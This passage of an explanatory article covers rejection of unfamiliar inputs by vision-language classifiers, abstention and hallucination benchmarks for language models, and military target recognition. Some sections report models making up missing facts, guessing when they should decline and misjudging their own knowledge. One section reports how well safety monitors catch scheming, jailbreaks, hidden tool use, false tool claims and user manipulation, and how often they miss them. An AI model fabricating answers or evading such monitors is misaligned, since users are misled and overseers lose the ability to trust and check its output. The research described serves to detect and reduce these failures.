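| MCM | 61 | 23 | 98 | 87 | 83 | 32 | 55.8 | 98 |
| GL-MCM | 51 | 47 | 88 | 86 | 68 | 32 | 52.4 | 96 |
| Mahalanobis | 96 | 2 | 0 | 81 | 39 | 0 | 34.9 | 96 |
| NegLabel | 47 | 2 | 38 | 49 | 89 | 70 | 36.5 | 89 |

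Every score accepts more than 80% of unknown pictures on at least one dataset. NegLabel is the best score on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-100 and digits. The Mahalanobis distance has the best average, but it accepts 96% of unknown pictures when used on ImageNet's classes.

Changing only the model can also change the result. On handwritten digits, MCM accepted 32% of unknown pictures with CLIP and 89% with SigLIP 2. In the comparison of three models, which score worked best depended on the model in 7 of 13 domains.

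Some of these figures don't measure how well a score recognizes new kinds of object. ImageNet, CIFAR and the digits have their own standard sets of unknowns, but for the other datasets the researchers used ordinary photographs from ImageNet's benchmark. A score can separate those from satellite images by the type of picture alone, which may explain how the Mahalanobis distance got a perfect 0%. Some of the photographs may also show objects on the dataset's class list, and accepting those isn't a mistake. If we count only the datasets with standard unknowns, five of the seven scores still exceed 80% on at least one dataset. The other two, the maximum logit and GL-MCM, reach at most 75% and 68%.

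### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by separating two kinds of information in the similarities. If ℓ is the list of similarities between a picture and the class names, then

level = largest ℓ

sharpness = largest ℓ − average ℓ

Level measures how well the picture matches its best-matching class name, and sharpness measures how much better that name matches than the others. Both measures also have versions for regions of the picture, since a real object usually stands out from its surroundings.

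A picture can look normal on one measure and odd on the other. The researchers give two examples from CLIP: a texture that matches the class names strongly but none of them in particular, and a street scene with a bus, where "truck" clearly wins although it is a weak match. With a query set of "truck, dog, chair" and invented similarities, the two pictures might compare with a genuine truck like this:

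| Picture | Truck | Dog | Chair | Level | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck (known) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Texture (unknown) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Bus (unknown) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The maximum logit is the level, so it can't tell the texture from the truck. MCM can't tell the bus from the truck, because all three similarities differ by the same amount and softmax ignores a constant shift. The researchers show that for K names and a high temperature T,

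MCM ≈ 1/K + sharpness ÷ (K × T)

With K = 3 and T = 1, the formula gives 0.360 for both the truck and the bus, and the exact value is 0.3605.

In an ordinary classifier, the largest logit dominates the energy score, but CLIP's similarities lie so close together that its energy score is nearly the logarithm of K plus the average similarity. The averages are 0.22 for the truck, 0.29 for the texture and 0.14 for the bus, so the texture scores as more familiar than the truck. This helps explain why the energy score accepts 97% of unknown pictures on ImageNet.

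The better measure depends on the domain. ImageNet's 1,000 class names are varied, so a familiar picture usually matches one name much better than the rest, which makes sharpness useful. When the classes are 200 species of bird, a photograph of a bird probably matches many of the names fairly well and a photograph of something else matches none, so level is useful. With these bird classes, the maximum logit accepts 2% of unknown pictures and MCM accepts 23%. Satellite images don't match any one of their class names much better than the others. In the comparison of models, MCM with CLIP had an AUROC of 0.20 on them, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because ordinary photographs matched a single name more distinctly than did the satellite images that the system was supposed to accept.

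The length of the class list also affects how rejection scores compare. When De la Jara and colleagues tested random subsets of ImageNet's classes against the same unknown pictures, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM as the list grew. This is probably because the highest of 1,000 match scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100, even for a picture that belongs to none of the classes. An operator who adds class names may therefore need a new rejection score as well as a new threshold.

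*Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) similarly argues that the main weakness is that the similarities become unreliable when conditions change, not only that the model lacks knowledge of unknown objects. It proposes training the model to match known pictures to their names more tightly, so that small departures stand out.

### What a list of extra words covers

NegLabel adds words meant to match pictures of anything outside the class list. These words lowered MCM's FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet, but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points on digits.

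The method's word choices changed little between domains, even though it picks words afresh for each query set. De la Jara and colleagues found that 89.5% to 93% of the words were the same as those for ImageNet. They conclude that the method depends on whether WordNet's vocabulary covers the difference between known and unknown inputs, which it does well for everyday objects. For digits, another reason may be that CLIP labelled only 38% of them correctly, so some genuine digits may have matched an extra word better than their own name.

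### Requiring several signals to agree

De la Jara and colleagues propose a remedy called the Complementary Evidence Guard, which adds level and sharpness to any existing score. It first runs 1,000 unlabelled pictures of known classes through the model. It then converts each of the three values for a new picture into a percentile among those pictures, and keeps the lowest:

guard score = min(percentile of original score, percentile of level, percentile of sharpness)

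If the texture is at the 45th percentile for the original score and for level, but at the 1st for sharpness, its guard score is 1%. The bus might get the same score because of its low level. A picture has to look normal on all three measures to pass.

This also makes the guard stricter with known pictures. A 5% threshold on one percentile rejects 5% of them, but the same threshold on the lowest of three rejects between 5% and 15%, depending on how often the same pictures fall below it on more than one measure. To keep 95% of known pictures, the threshold must be between about 1.7% and 5%. Its exact value is chosen using a second set of 1,000 known pictures, without any unknown ones.

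On the five datasets with standard unknowns, the guard reduced the average FPR95 of every score tested, by 9 to 36 points. MCM's fell from 42.6% to 30.5% and GL-MCM's from 38.1% to 28.8%. The choice of original score also mattered much less with the guard. Among five scores that use no extra words or fitted features, the gap between best and worst shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3.

Adding more tests does not by itself explain the improvement, because MCM's figure rose to 54.1% when the researchers replaced level and sharpness with random noise. Fisher's method, which Sandia's target recognizers used to combine evidence, did slightly better than taking the minimum (29.6% against 30.6%, averaged over the five scores). The researchers kept the minimum so that one abnormal signal would be enough for rejection.

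The table shows MCM's FPR95 without and with the guard on six of the thirteen domains in the model comparison. "Mixed styles" contains photographs, drawings, clip art and other kinds of picture.

| Domain | CLIP | CLIP with guard | SigLIP 2 | SigLIP 2 with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60.7% | 53.9% | 52.1% | 58.5% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 4.0% | 21.2% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8% | 57.4% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
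| Digits | 31.5% | 15.3% | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Satellite | 99.6% | 65.0% | 99.7% | 75.1% |
| Mixed styles | 90.3% | 85.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Mean of all 13 | 48.2% | 34.9% | 47.4% | 38.8% |

In the worst domain, the guarded system still accepts about 85% of unknown pictures with CLIP and 87% with SigLIP 2. Some of those pictures may show objects on the list, but the satellite figures are also far too high for a system that must work unsupervised. The guard also barely helps with near unknowns, whose classes closely resemble the known ones. On ImageNet with CLIP, it halved the share of plant pictures accepted, from 32% to 16%, but on SSB-hard, a set of near unknowns, it reduced the share only from 89% to 86%. The guard cannot catch an unknown picture that looks normal on all three measures.

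The guard can also make results worse. The researchers developed it with CLIP on smaller samples of the same five standard datasets, then applied it unchanged to SigLIP 2 and PE-Core. The average improved for both models, but five of the ten individual results got worse. A gentler version, which gives the original score two-thirds of the weight, never raised FPR95 by more than about one point in a wider test of nine models. But it also lost most of the benefit, reducing MCM's average with CLIP only from 48.2% to 46.0%.

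De la Jara and colleagues advise engineers to report results for the worst domain as well as the average, and to test again whenever the domain or the model changes. This is sensible, but each new test requires unknown pictures suited to the new domain. An operator who types a new list of class names into a working system probably won't have such pictures.

### Letting the model name the object

Multimodal language models such as GPT-4o can label a picture in their own words, so they don't need a list of classes. When they are given one, they sometimes produce an answer that isn't on it. Kisel and colleagues gave four of these models all 1,000 ImageNet class names and told them to choose one. GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list for 5.3% of all pictures, and for 16.4% of the pictures in which annotators had found no listed object. For LLaVA-OneVision, the figures were 26.8% and 42.5%.

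If we count such an answer as a rejection, GPT-4o accepted about 95% of the pictures with a listed object and 84% of those without one, so it separated the two groups no better than a poor rejection score would. However, nobody had told the models that they could reject a picture, and the pictures without a listed object came from ImageNet itself, so many of them probably resemble a listed class.

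Giving models a list of options seems to make them less likely to decline, even when they are allowed to. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026), models answered correctly in only 3% to 33.5% of cases when "None of the above" was the correct answer. In *VisionTrap* (2025), GPT-4o declined more unanswerable questions about pictures when the options were removed.

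If a model working without the list can call the harvester a "combine harvester", comparing that name with "tank, truck, bus" shows that the object is none of them. A system that only ranks those three names can't do this, however well its embeddings represent harvesters.

But the system still has to decide whether a free answer means the same as a name on its list. In one example from Kisel and colleagues, the correct label was "suspension bridge" and Qwen3-VL answered "Brooklyn bridge". A literal comparison would reject this correct answer, so they convert each answer to the listed name with the most similar text embedding. This suits a test of accuracy, but it again gives unfamiliar objects a listed name, because even "combine harvester" has a nearest name among "tank, truck, bus". The system could reject answers that aren't similar enough to any listed name, but then it would need a rejection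 score and a threshold for words.

Letting a model answer without a class list doesn't consistently improve its accuracy either. Measured against ImageNet's original labels, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 63.9% with the list to 68.7% without it, while GPT-4o's fell from 75.4% to 70.9%. SigLIP 2, choosing from the list, reached 84%.

Models often give vague answers when they answer in their own words. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, asked models to name flowers, dishes and pets, and had a language model grade the answers. Qwen2.5-VL gave the exact name 38% of the time and a much broader one, such as "dog" for a Samoyed, 39%. It was wrong 15% of the time and declined to answer only 1.4%. On cars and aircraft, three-quarters of its answers were broad. A broad answer can be usefully cautious, but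 "vehicle" doesn't help an operator who needs to know whether the object is a tank.

The researchers then trained the model to be more specific. For each training picture it made ten attempts, and an attempt earned a reward if it was as specific as the best correct one. Exact answers rose to 63% and wrong ones stayed at 15%, but the model stopped declining altogether, because declining earned a reward only if none of the ten attempts produced a correct name, even a broad one. On cars and aircraft, wrong answers rose from 8% to 14.5%. All the test pictures showed ordinary things with established names, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would call an object it had never encountered.

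Vision-language models trained on large datasets still fail to recognize some concepts. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected pictures of 560 unusual concepts, including recent inventions, fictional objects and things specific to one culture. They tested 37 models that compare pictures with text. They counted a concept as recognized if its picture matched its name better than 95% of ordinary pictures matched any of the names. The best model recognized 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of a harder subset. Models from 2025 averaged 52.4% on the harder subset, barely above the 51.4% average for 2024 models, and did slightly worse than the 2024 models on the full set.

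These figures probably understate what the models can do. The researchers kept some mistaken results from their web searches, and they chose the harder subset for its low similarity to the assigned names, which would tend to concentrate such mistakes there. Their test also covers models that match pictures to names, whereas GPT-4o writes its own answers, but such a model still has to recognize what it sees. If it calls an unfamiliar decoy a "tank", the answer exactly matches a name on the operator's list, so comparing the words won't reveal the mistake.

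## Language models asked about what they do not know

A vision-language model chooses from a list of names, so an object is unknown if it fits none of them. Users can ask a chatbot anything and its answer can be any text, so engineers have no list of known classes they can use to define an unfamiliar question.

The counterpart of rejection is *abstention*. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly as any response that avoids a direct answer, including saying "I don't know", asking for more detail, pointing out a mistake in the question or answering only part of it.

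### What can make a question unanswerable

The first six reasons in this table are the ones that Kirichenko and colleagues use to group their tests.

| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Who was the first person to make fire? |
| False premise | In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Answer may be out of date | Who is the world chess champion? |
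| Matter of opinion | Is it better to live in a city or in the country? |
| Missing facts | My dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much is that? |
| Unclear intent | How long does it take to get to Georgia? |
| The model lacks the fact | How many people lived in a certain village in 1951? |
| The task is too hard for the model | What are the prime factors of this 400-digit number? |

An experimenter can label most questions of the first six kinds as unanswerable before testing any model. Whether a question of the last two kinds is answerable depends on the model. One model may have learned the village's population while another has not, and the experimenter can find out only by asking them.

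Many pet owners have asked questions similar to the dose question, so a detector that looks for unusual inputs would probably not flag it. To abstain, the model has to recognize that the question leaves out the dog's weight.

### Why guessing can pay

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing right on each of 1,000 questions, guessing earns about 200 points and abstaining earns none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading keeps models guessing, because developers tune and compare models on such tests.

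A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs p points and abstaining earns 0, a model with probability q of being right gains by answering only when

q > p ÷ (1 + p)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with 3 points, more than 75%. The penalty works like a rejection threshold, but it helps only if the model can reasonably estimate q, its probability of being right.

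Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. The researchers argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Their reasoning is related to the Good–Turing estimator for unseen species.

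Later training can improve or worsen a model's ability to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the open model Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. Learning from example answers and from human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question but worsened it on questions with missing facts. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, reduced abstention. The researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers affects how the model handles questions that have none. Another example may be the vision-language model that Angheben and colleagues trained to name flowers and pets more exactly, which stopped declining to answer altogether.

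### A signal for familiar names

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. It found a group of features that is active by default when the model responds to a user and leads to replies such as "I don't know". Other features respond to well-known names and suppress the first group.

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the features for known names switched off the model's default refusal, and it answered "basketball". For Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the default stayed on and the model declined. When they activated the known-name features artificially, the model invented a sport for Batkin.

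A model can recognize a name without having learned the particular fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers attribute this to the name being familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model couldn't recall a correct title. In the terms used for images, Batkin is a far unknown and Karpathy's list of papers is a near one. The evidence comes from a few prompts to a single model, so other models may work differently.

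### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

AbstentionBench draws on 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues ran it on 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and several sizes of Llama. They mainly measured how often each model abstained on the unanswerable questions. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and was 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample.

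How often models abstained depended heavily on the kind of question. They abstained on nearly all of one set of questions with no known answer, but on almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a medical set. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on some questions with false premises, but not overall. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average.

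Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where this training is supposed to help most. For some of the mathematics questions, the researchers took word problems and removed everything except the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts.

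Letting one of these models reason for longer, from 512 tokens (pieces of text) up to 4,096, made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. Its written reasoning often included doubts even when its final answer did not. Both were early open models, and changing how much o1 reasoned gave mixed results, so the decline in abstention may not apply to later reasoning models.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for signs that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable. They gave five open models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so on 17% to 54% of the problems. In other cases they made up the missing information or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens. One problem used an undefined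 operation, ⊗, and a model's reasoning kept returning to the missing definition without reaching a conclusion.

The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each model's internal activity to separate solvable problems from unsolvable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most of these classifiers were more than 80% accurate. This test has the same weakness as the "oracle" for images. The classifiers were trained and tested on problems from the same dataset, so they may have learned signs of that dataset's edits. But when the researchers interrupted the models and asked why a problem was unsolvable, they often got a correct explanation.

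Using the classifier to decide when to encourage abstention raised the lowest of the five rates from 17% to 61%. Accuracy on solvable problems changed by less than 3 percentage points in all five models. At least for problems like these, a model can abstain much more often without losing many correct answers.

### Ordinary and strict instructions

Instructions alone can also make a large difference. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built Abstain-MMMU, a test based on university-level questions about pictures. They made 253 of its 553 questions unanswerable by masking or blurring the picture, rewriting the question or adding a contradiction. Ordinary instructions allowed the models to abstain but didn't press them to consider it, while strict instructions spelled out consequences for wrong answers.

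| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions, ordinary | Same, strict | Correct on answerable questions, ordinary | Same, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |

Sonnet 4.5's abstention rate on the unanswerable questions rose by 40 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by only one. It could evidently detect many of the flaws but rarely acted on them under ordinary instructions. With another prompt that asked it to reason about whether the evidence was available before answering, it did better still, abstaining on 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and answering 64.3% of the others correctly.

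The models missed some kinds of flaw much more often than others. With strict instructions and step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 78.5% of the questions rewritten to ask for something unavailable, but on only 26.2% of those with part of the picture masked or cropped. In a companion test with long documents, it abstained on 86.4% of questions when the evidence was missing and on 37.6% when the document contradicted itself. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when a gap is obvious and otherwise try to answer from what remains.

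Adding a second copy of the model to check the first one's answers caused a larger drop in accuracy on answerable questions. Under strict instructions, the pair of Sonnet 4.5 models abstained on 90.1% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 36.3% of the answerable ones correctly.

The test may be easier than real use. Two vision-language models screened each altered question, and the researchers discarded it if both gave a justified answer. This removed some questions that were still answerable, but it may also have removed questions whose flaws models tend to miss.

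### The most accurate model and the one that guesses least

These results cover models from 2025 and earlier. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes more recent figures for one kind of unanswerable question, where the model doesn't know the relevant fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test, which originally had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without web search or other tools, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

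One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong. A model can also decline. The test's two main measures are

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The most accurate model on its page, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting, answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model answered 22% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, is therefore 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%.

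Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its accuracy isn't among the published highlights, but its net score is outside the top three and so no higher than 46. Together, these figures imply that it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which by a similar calculation gives an accuracy of about 59%.

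The table adds two models from the original 2025 test. The last column gives the share of each model's answers that were wrong, ignoring partly correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
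| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | at most 48% | 2–4% | 4% | at least 4% |

The figures suggest that knowledge and abstention are separate skills. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Argon but guessed far more often when it did not know the answer. Jackson and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that larger models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

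However, a low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily make an answer trustworthy. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer far more often than GPT-5, but it also answered far fewer questions correctly, so more than half of the answers each model gave were wrong. Users who saw only those answers would have noticed little difference in reliability. The 2026 models in the table gave a much smaller share of wrong answers, even though Artificial Analysis had made the test harder.

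The hallucination rate resembles the share of unknown inputs that an image classifier accepts. But unlike FPR95, which is measured with the classifier accepting 95% of known inputs, the hallucination rate does not require a language model to give a fixed share of the facts it knows. A model can therefore lower its rate by declining questions it could answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%, and its net score is 40. If it becomes more cautious and gives 40 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, its hallucination rate falls to 4 ÷ 60, about 7%, but its net score also falls to 36.

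The published figures are not enough to determine whether Argon withholds correct answers in this way or knows less than Fable 5.1. An experimenter could test this by requiring Argon to answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right.

Whether a model should give up some correct answers to avoid wrong ones depends on how much harm the wrong ones do. The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer. If it subtracted 3, Fable 5.1 would fall from 46 to about 2, while Carbon would score about 45 and Argon up to 42. A model that declined every question would score 0 under any penalty, and a score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

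A low rate on this test is also weak evidence of how a model handles other kinds of unanswerable question. Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model never has to reject a false premise or ask for missing information, such as a dog's weight. On AbstentionBench, success with one kind of question did not guarantee success with another. Reliability varied by subject even among factual questions, with different models leading in law, business and health in 2025. Someone building a veterinary assistant would need to test it on incomplete questions from pet owners as well as on facts about drugs.

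### Models' estimates of their own abilities

A model could abstain more selectively if it could predict when it would succeed. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Fable is a much stronger model.

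Variengien then let models search the web and write code to test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. The small change came mostly from models finding out how recent their training data was and inferring that they were newer than they had assumed. Variengien suggests that the models' estimates come more from descriptions of older models in the training data than from their own performance. These were quick experiments, published in December 2026.

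Earlier work found the opposite error. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they would succeed at particular tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except among Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. The two results don't establish that models have switched from overconfidence to underconfidence, because estimating an overall benchmark score differs from predicting success on one task.

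Models can also underrate their knowledge of individual facts. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as stock prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%, and it answered correctly on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. If it had declined to answer on all of those, it would have lost about half of its correct answers. Some models made the opposite error, claiming to know facts from up to seven quarters after their measured knowledge ended.

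Training can improve a model's estimates of its own accuracy, but the improvement may not carry over to other subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict how likely they were to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics held out from training.

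Much of this gain came from predicting how strongly the model favoured one answer, whether or not it was right. Yax and colleagues measure this as

consistency = 1 − entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ log(number of options)

If a model gives four options probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, the model still has only a 1% chance of choosing the right one.

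On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, the models' estimates followed accuracy closely. On medical topics absent from training, the estimates of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, so many of its confident errors went undetected. Estimates followed consistency more and accuracy less as questions moved further from the training topics. A wider range of questions would therefore weaken the signal that best detects confident mistakes.

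Researchers disagree about whether models monitor their own knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) reports growing evidence that leading models since early 2024 can use their own confidence. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, find the current evidence insufficient. They re-examined an earlier experiment in which models had to predict labels based on their own internal states, and found that classifiers given only the input did equally well.

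An engineer can use a reliable prediction even if it comes from the wording of the question. But its source matters when the domain widens, because a model that has only learned that questions about obscure villages are hard may not recognize hard questions about a new subject.

### Rejection scores applied to answers

Engineers can also compute a rejection score for a model's answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues tried several on Abstain-MMMU, with mostly poor results:

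- *Maximum probability*, the softmax score from image classification, did so badly with Qwen 2.5 that the best threshold rejected every question.
- *Self-consistency* asks the same question ten times and abstains if no answer gets a majority. With Sonnet 4.5, it caught only 17.3% of the unanswerable questions and did worse overall than abstaining at random.
- *Self-evaluation* asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct. This caught 84.9% of the unanswerable questions, but Sonnet 4.5 then answered only 29.3% of the others correctly.

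Self-consistency, like softmax with images, measures how uncertain a model is about which answer to give, so it can miss errors when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. For example, if one component is masked in a picture of a circuit, the visible part may suggest a single plausible value, which the model may then give repeatedly even if it is wrong.

Stated confidence worked better on long documents. Sonnet 4.5 rated its confidence from 1 to 5. With the best threshold, these ratings caught 76.6% of the unanswerable questions, while the model answered 60.0% of the answerable ones correctly. On the picture questions, the best threshold caught only 5.5% of the unanswerable questions, because the model was highly confident whether or not a question had an answer. The researchers chose both thresholds using the test questions, so even these results are optimistic.

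### Safety classifiers and unfamiliar failures

Developers often use a second model, called a safety classifier, to read conversations and flag harmful ones. Like an image classifier, it can fail on types of harm that were absent from its training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Commercial classifiers are trained on so many kinds of failure that a new one is hard to find, so the researchers trained their own classifier on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and held back seven types of failure for the test.

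They then added two detectors of unfamiliar inputs. One measures *perplexity*, or how improbable the text is under a model trained on safe conversations. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the classifier's features. The system adds a weighted sum of these scores to the classifier's score. The table gives the share of failures that a medium-sized model catches when the threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

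| Type of failure | Classifier alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (tricks to bypass safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
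| Insecure computer code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Across the seven unfamiliar types of failure, the classifier caught 31% on average, and the detectors raised this to 39%. (Feng and colleagues report averages of 39% and 46%, which also include the familiar failures.) The detectors helped most with jailbreaks but hardly at all with insecure code or deception about tools. A false claim about a tool may be only a few words long, and averaging perplexity over the whole conversation hides it.

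The detectors still compared well with using a larger model. In another family of models, the smallest model with a detector, at 1.5 billion parameters, matched or outperformed a classifier about 20 times its size.

The detectors can also flag harmless conversations just because they are unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis distance made it flag 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili examples to the data used to fit the detector cut this to 7.6%, without reducing the share of harmful conversations caught. This fix takes little data for a single language, but developers would have to identify each kind of harmless unfamiliar input and add examples of it.

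Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training would solve the problem. They trained one classifier on the original data plus six of the seven held-back types, then tested it on the seventh. This classifier might improve only because one of the six types closely resembles the seventh. To allow for this, they also trained six separate classifiers, each on the original data plus one of the six types, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it.

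The single classifier trained on varied data did much better than the six separate ones at catching hidden tool use and scheming, but performed similarly on most other types. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data helps with some unfamiliar failures, but that developers should not rely on it alone. Their comparison may understate the benefit because each of the six classifiers could flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could raise up to six times as many false alarms as the single classifier.

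## Field trials and systems in use

Laboratory tests of target recognition mostly use small images with one vehicle in the middle. The US Army has also spent decades testing recognizers on whole scenes, where the software first has to find the vehicles among trees, rocks and buildings. Ratches (2011) summarized the results for the Army Research Laboratory in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*. Recognizers performed usefully in scenes with little clutter but raised an unacceptable number of false alarms in scenes with medium or heavy clutter.

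The military keeps the detailed figures secret, so Ratches describes the pattern without error rates and admits that the conclusions are hard to support from public sources.

### What the Army's trials found

The Army wants these systems mainly for speed. In 2011 people were still much better than software at telling targets from their surroundings, but they were too slow to search everything their sensors covered. In studies that Ratches cites, operators with the software's help could find targets about ten times faster than operators without it.

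False alarms take away that advantage because the operator has to examine each one. In ground combat there can be so many that the operator switches the aid off. Acting on a false alarm is also dangerous, since a tank crew that fires at a rock reveals its own position.

Recognizers did somewhat better from the air than on the ground. A vehicle seen from above has a simpler outline and looks less like the clutter around it. The software can also use the aircraft's altitude to estimate how large a target should appear. A sensor on the ground points towards the horizon, so the same image can contain a bush 50 metres away and a tank 3 kilometres away.

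Performance also fell as the task became more detailed. Software was worse at telling a truck from a tank than at detecting a vehicle, and worse still at telling one model of tank from another. The time of day, recent rain, movement and firing the gun all change a vehicle's infrared image. Ratches stresses that a measured error rate applies only to the software, training data and test scenes that produced it.

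Systems worked better on some narrower tasks. A surveillance system can compare a new image with an earlier one of the same place and report what has changed. Rocks and trees that appear in both images raise fewer alarms, and the software doesn't have to recognize them.

Developers can use simulated scenes to test a system against more kinds of background. In experiments that Ratches describes, simulated scenes predicted the share of targets detected quite well, but their false-alarm rates, which matter more for rejection, were very different from those in real scenes. This is probably because false alarms come from the background, and the simulated backgrounds contained different target-like shapes from the real ones.

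### Why clutter is hard to measure

Ratches considers a reliable measure of clutter one of the field's greatest unmet challenges. Without one, "low" and "medium" clutter are matters of opinion, so it's hard to predict whether a recognizer that worked at one site will work at another.

In *Automatic target recognition*, Schachter (2020) treats target recognizers as products that buyers have to test. Its first chapter, *Definitions and Performance Measures*, explains why attempts to measure clutter have been circular. If a recognizer performs badly on some images, their clutter must be high for that recognizer, but another recognizer that uses different features may perform well on the same images. And a program that could measure clutter perfectly would have to distinguish clutter from targets, which would make it a target recognizer.

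A common way of setting the threshold shows how clutter can defeat a system. Most of the recognizers in Ratches's review use a *constant false alarm rate* method, which starts from the number of false alarms the user will tolerate. In one version for radar, the software averages the brightness around each pixel and flags the pixel if it exceeds a fixed multiple of that average. Under the standard model of radar noise, the probability that a background pixel exceeds a threshold T is

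P = e^(−T ÷ m)
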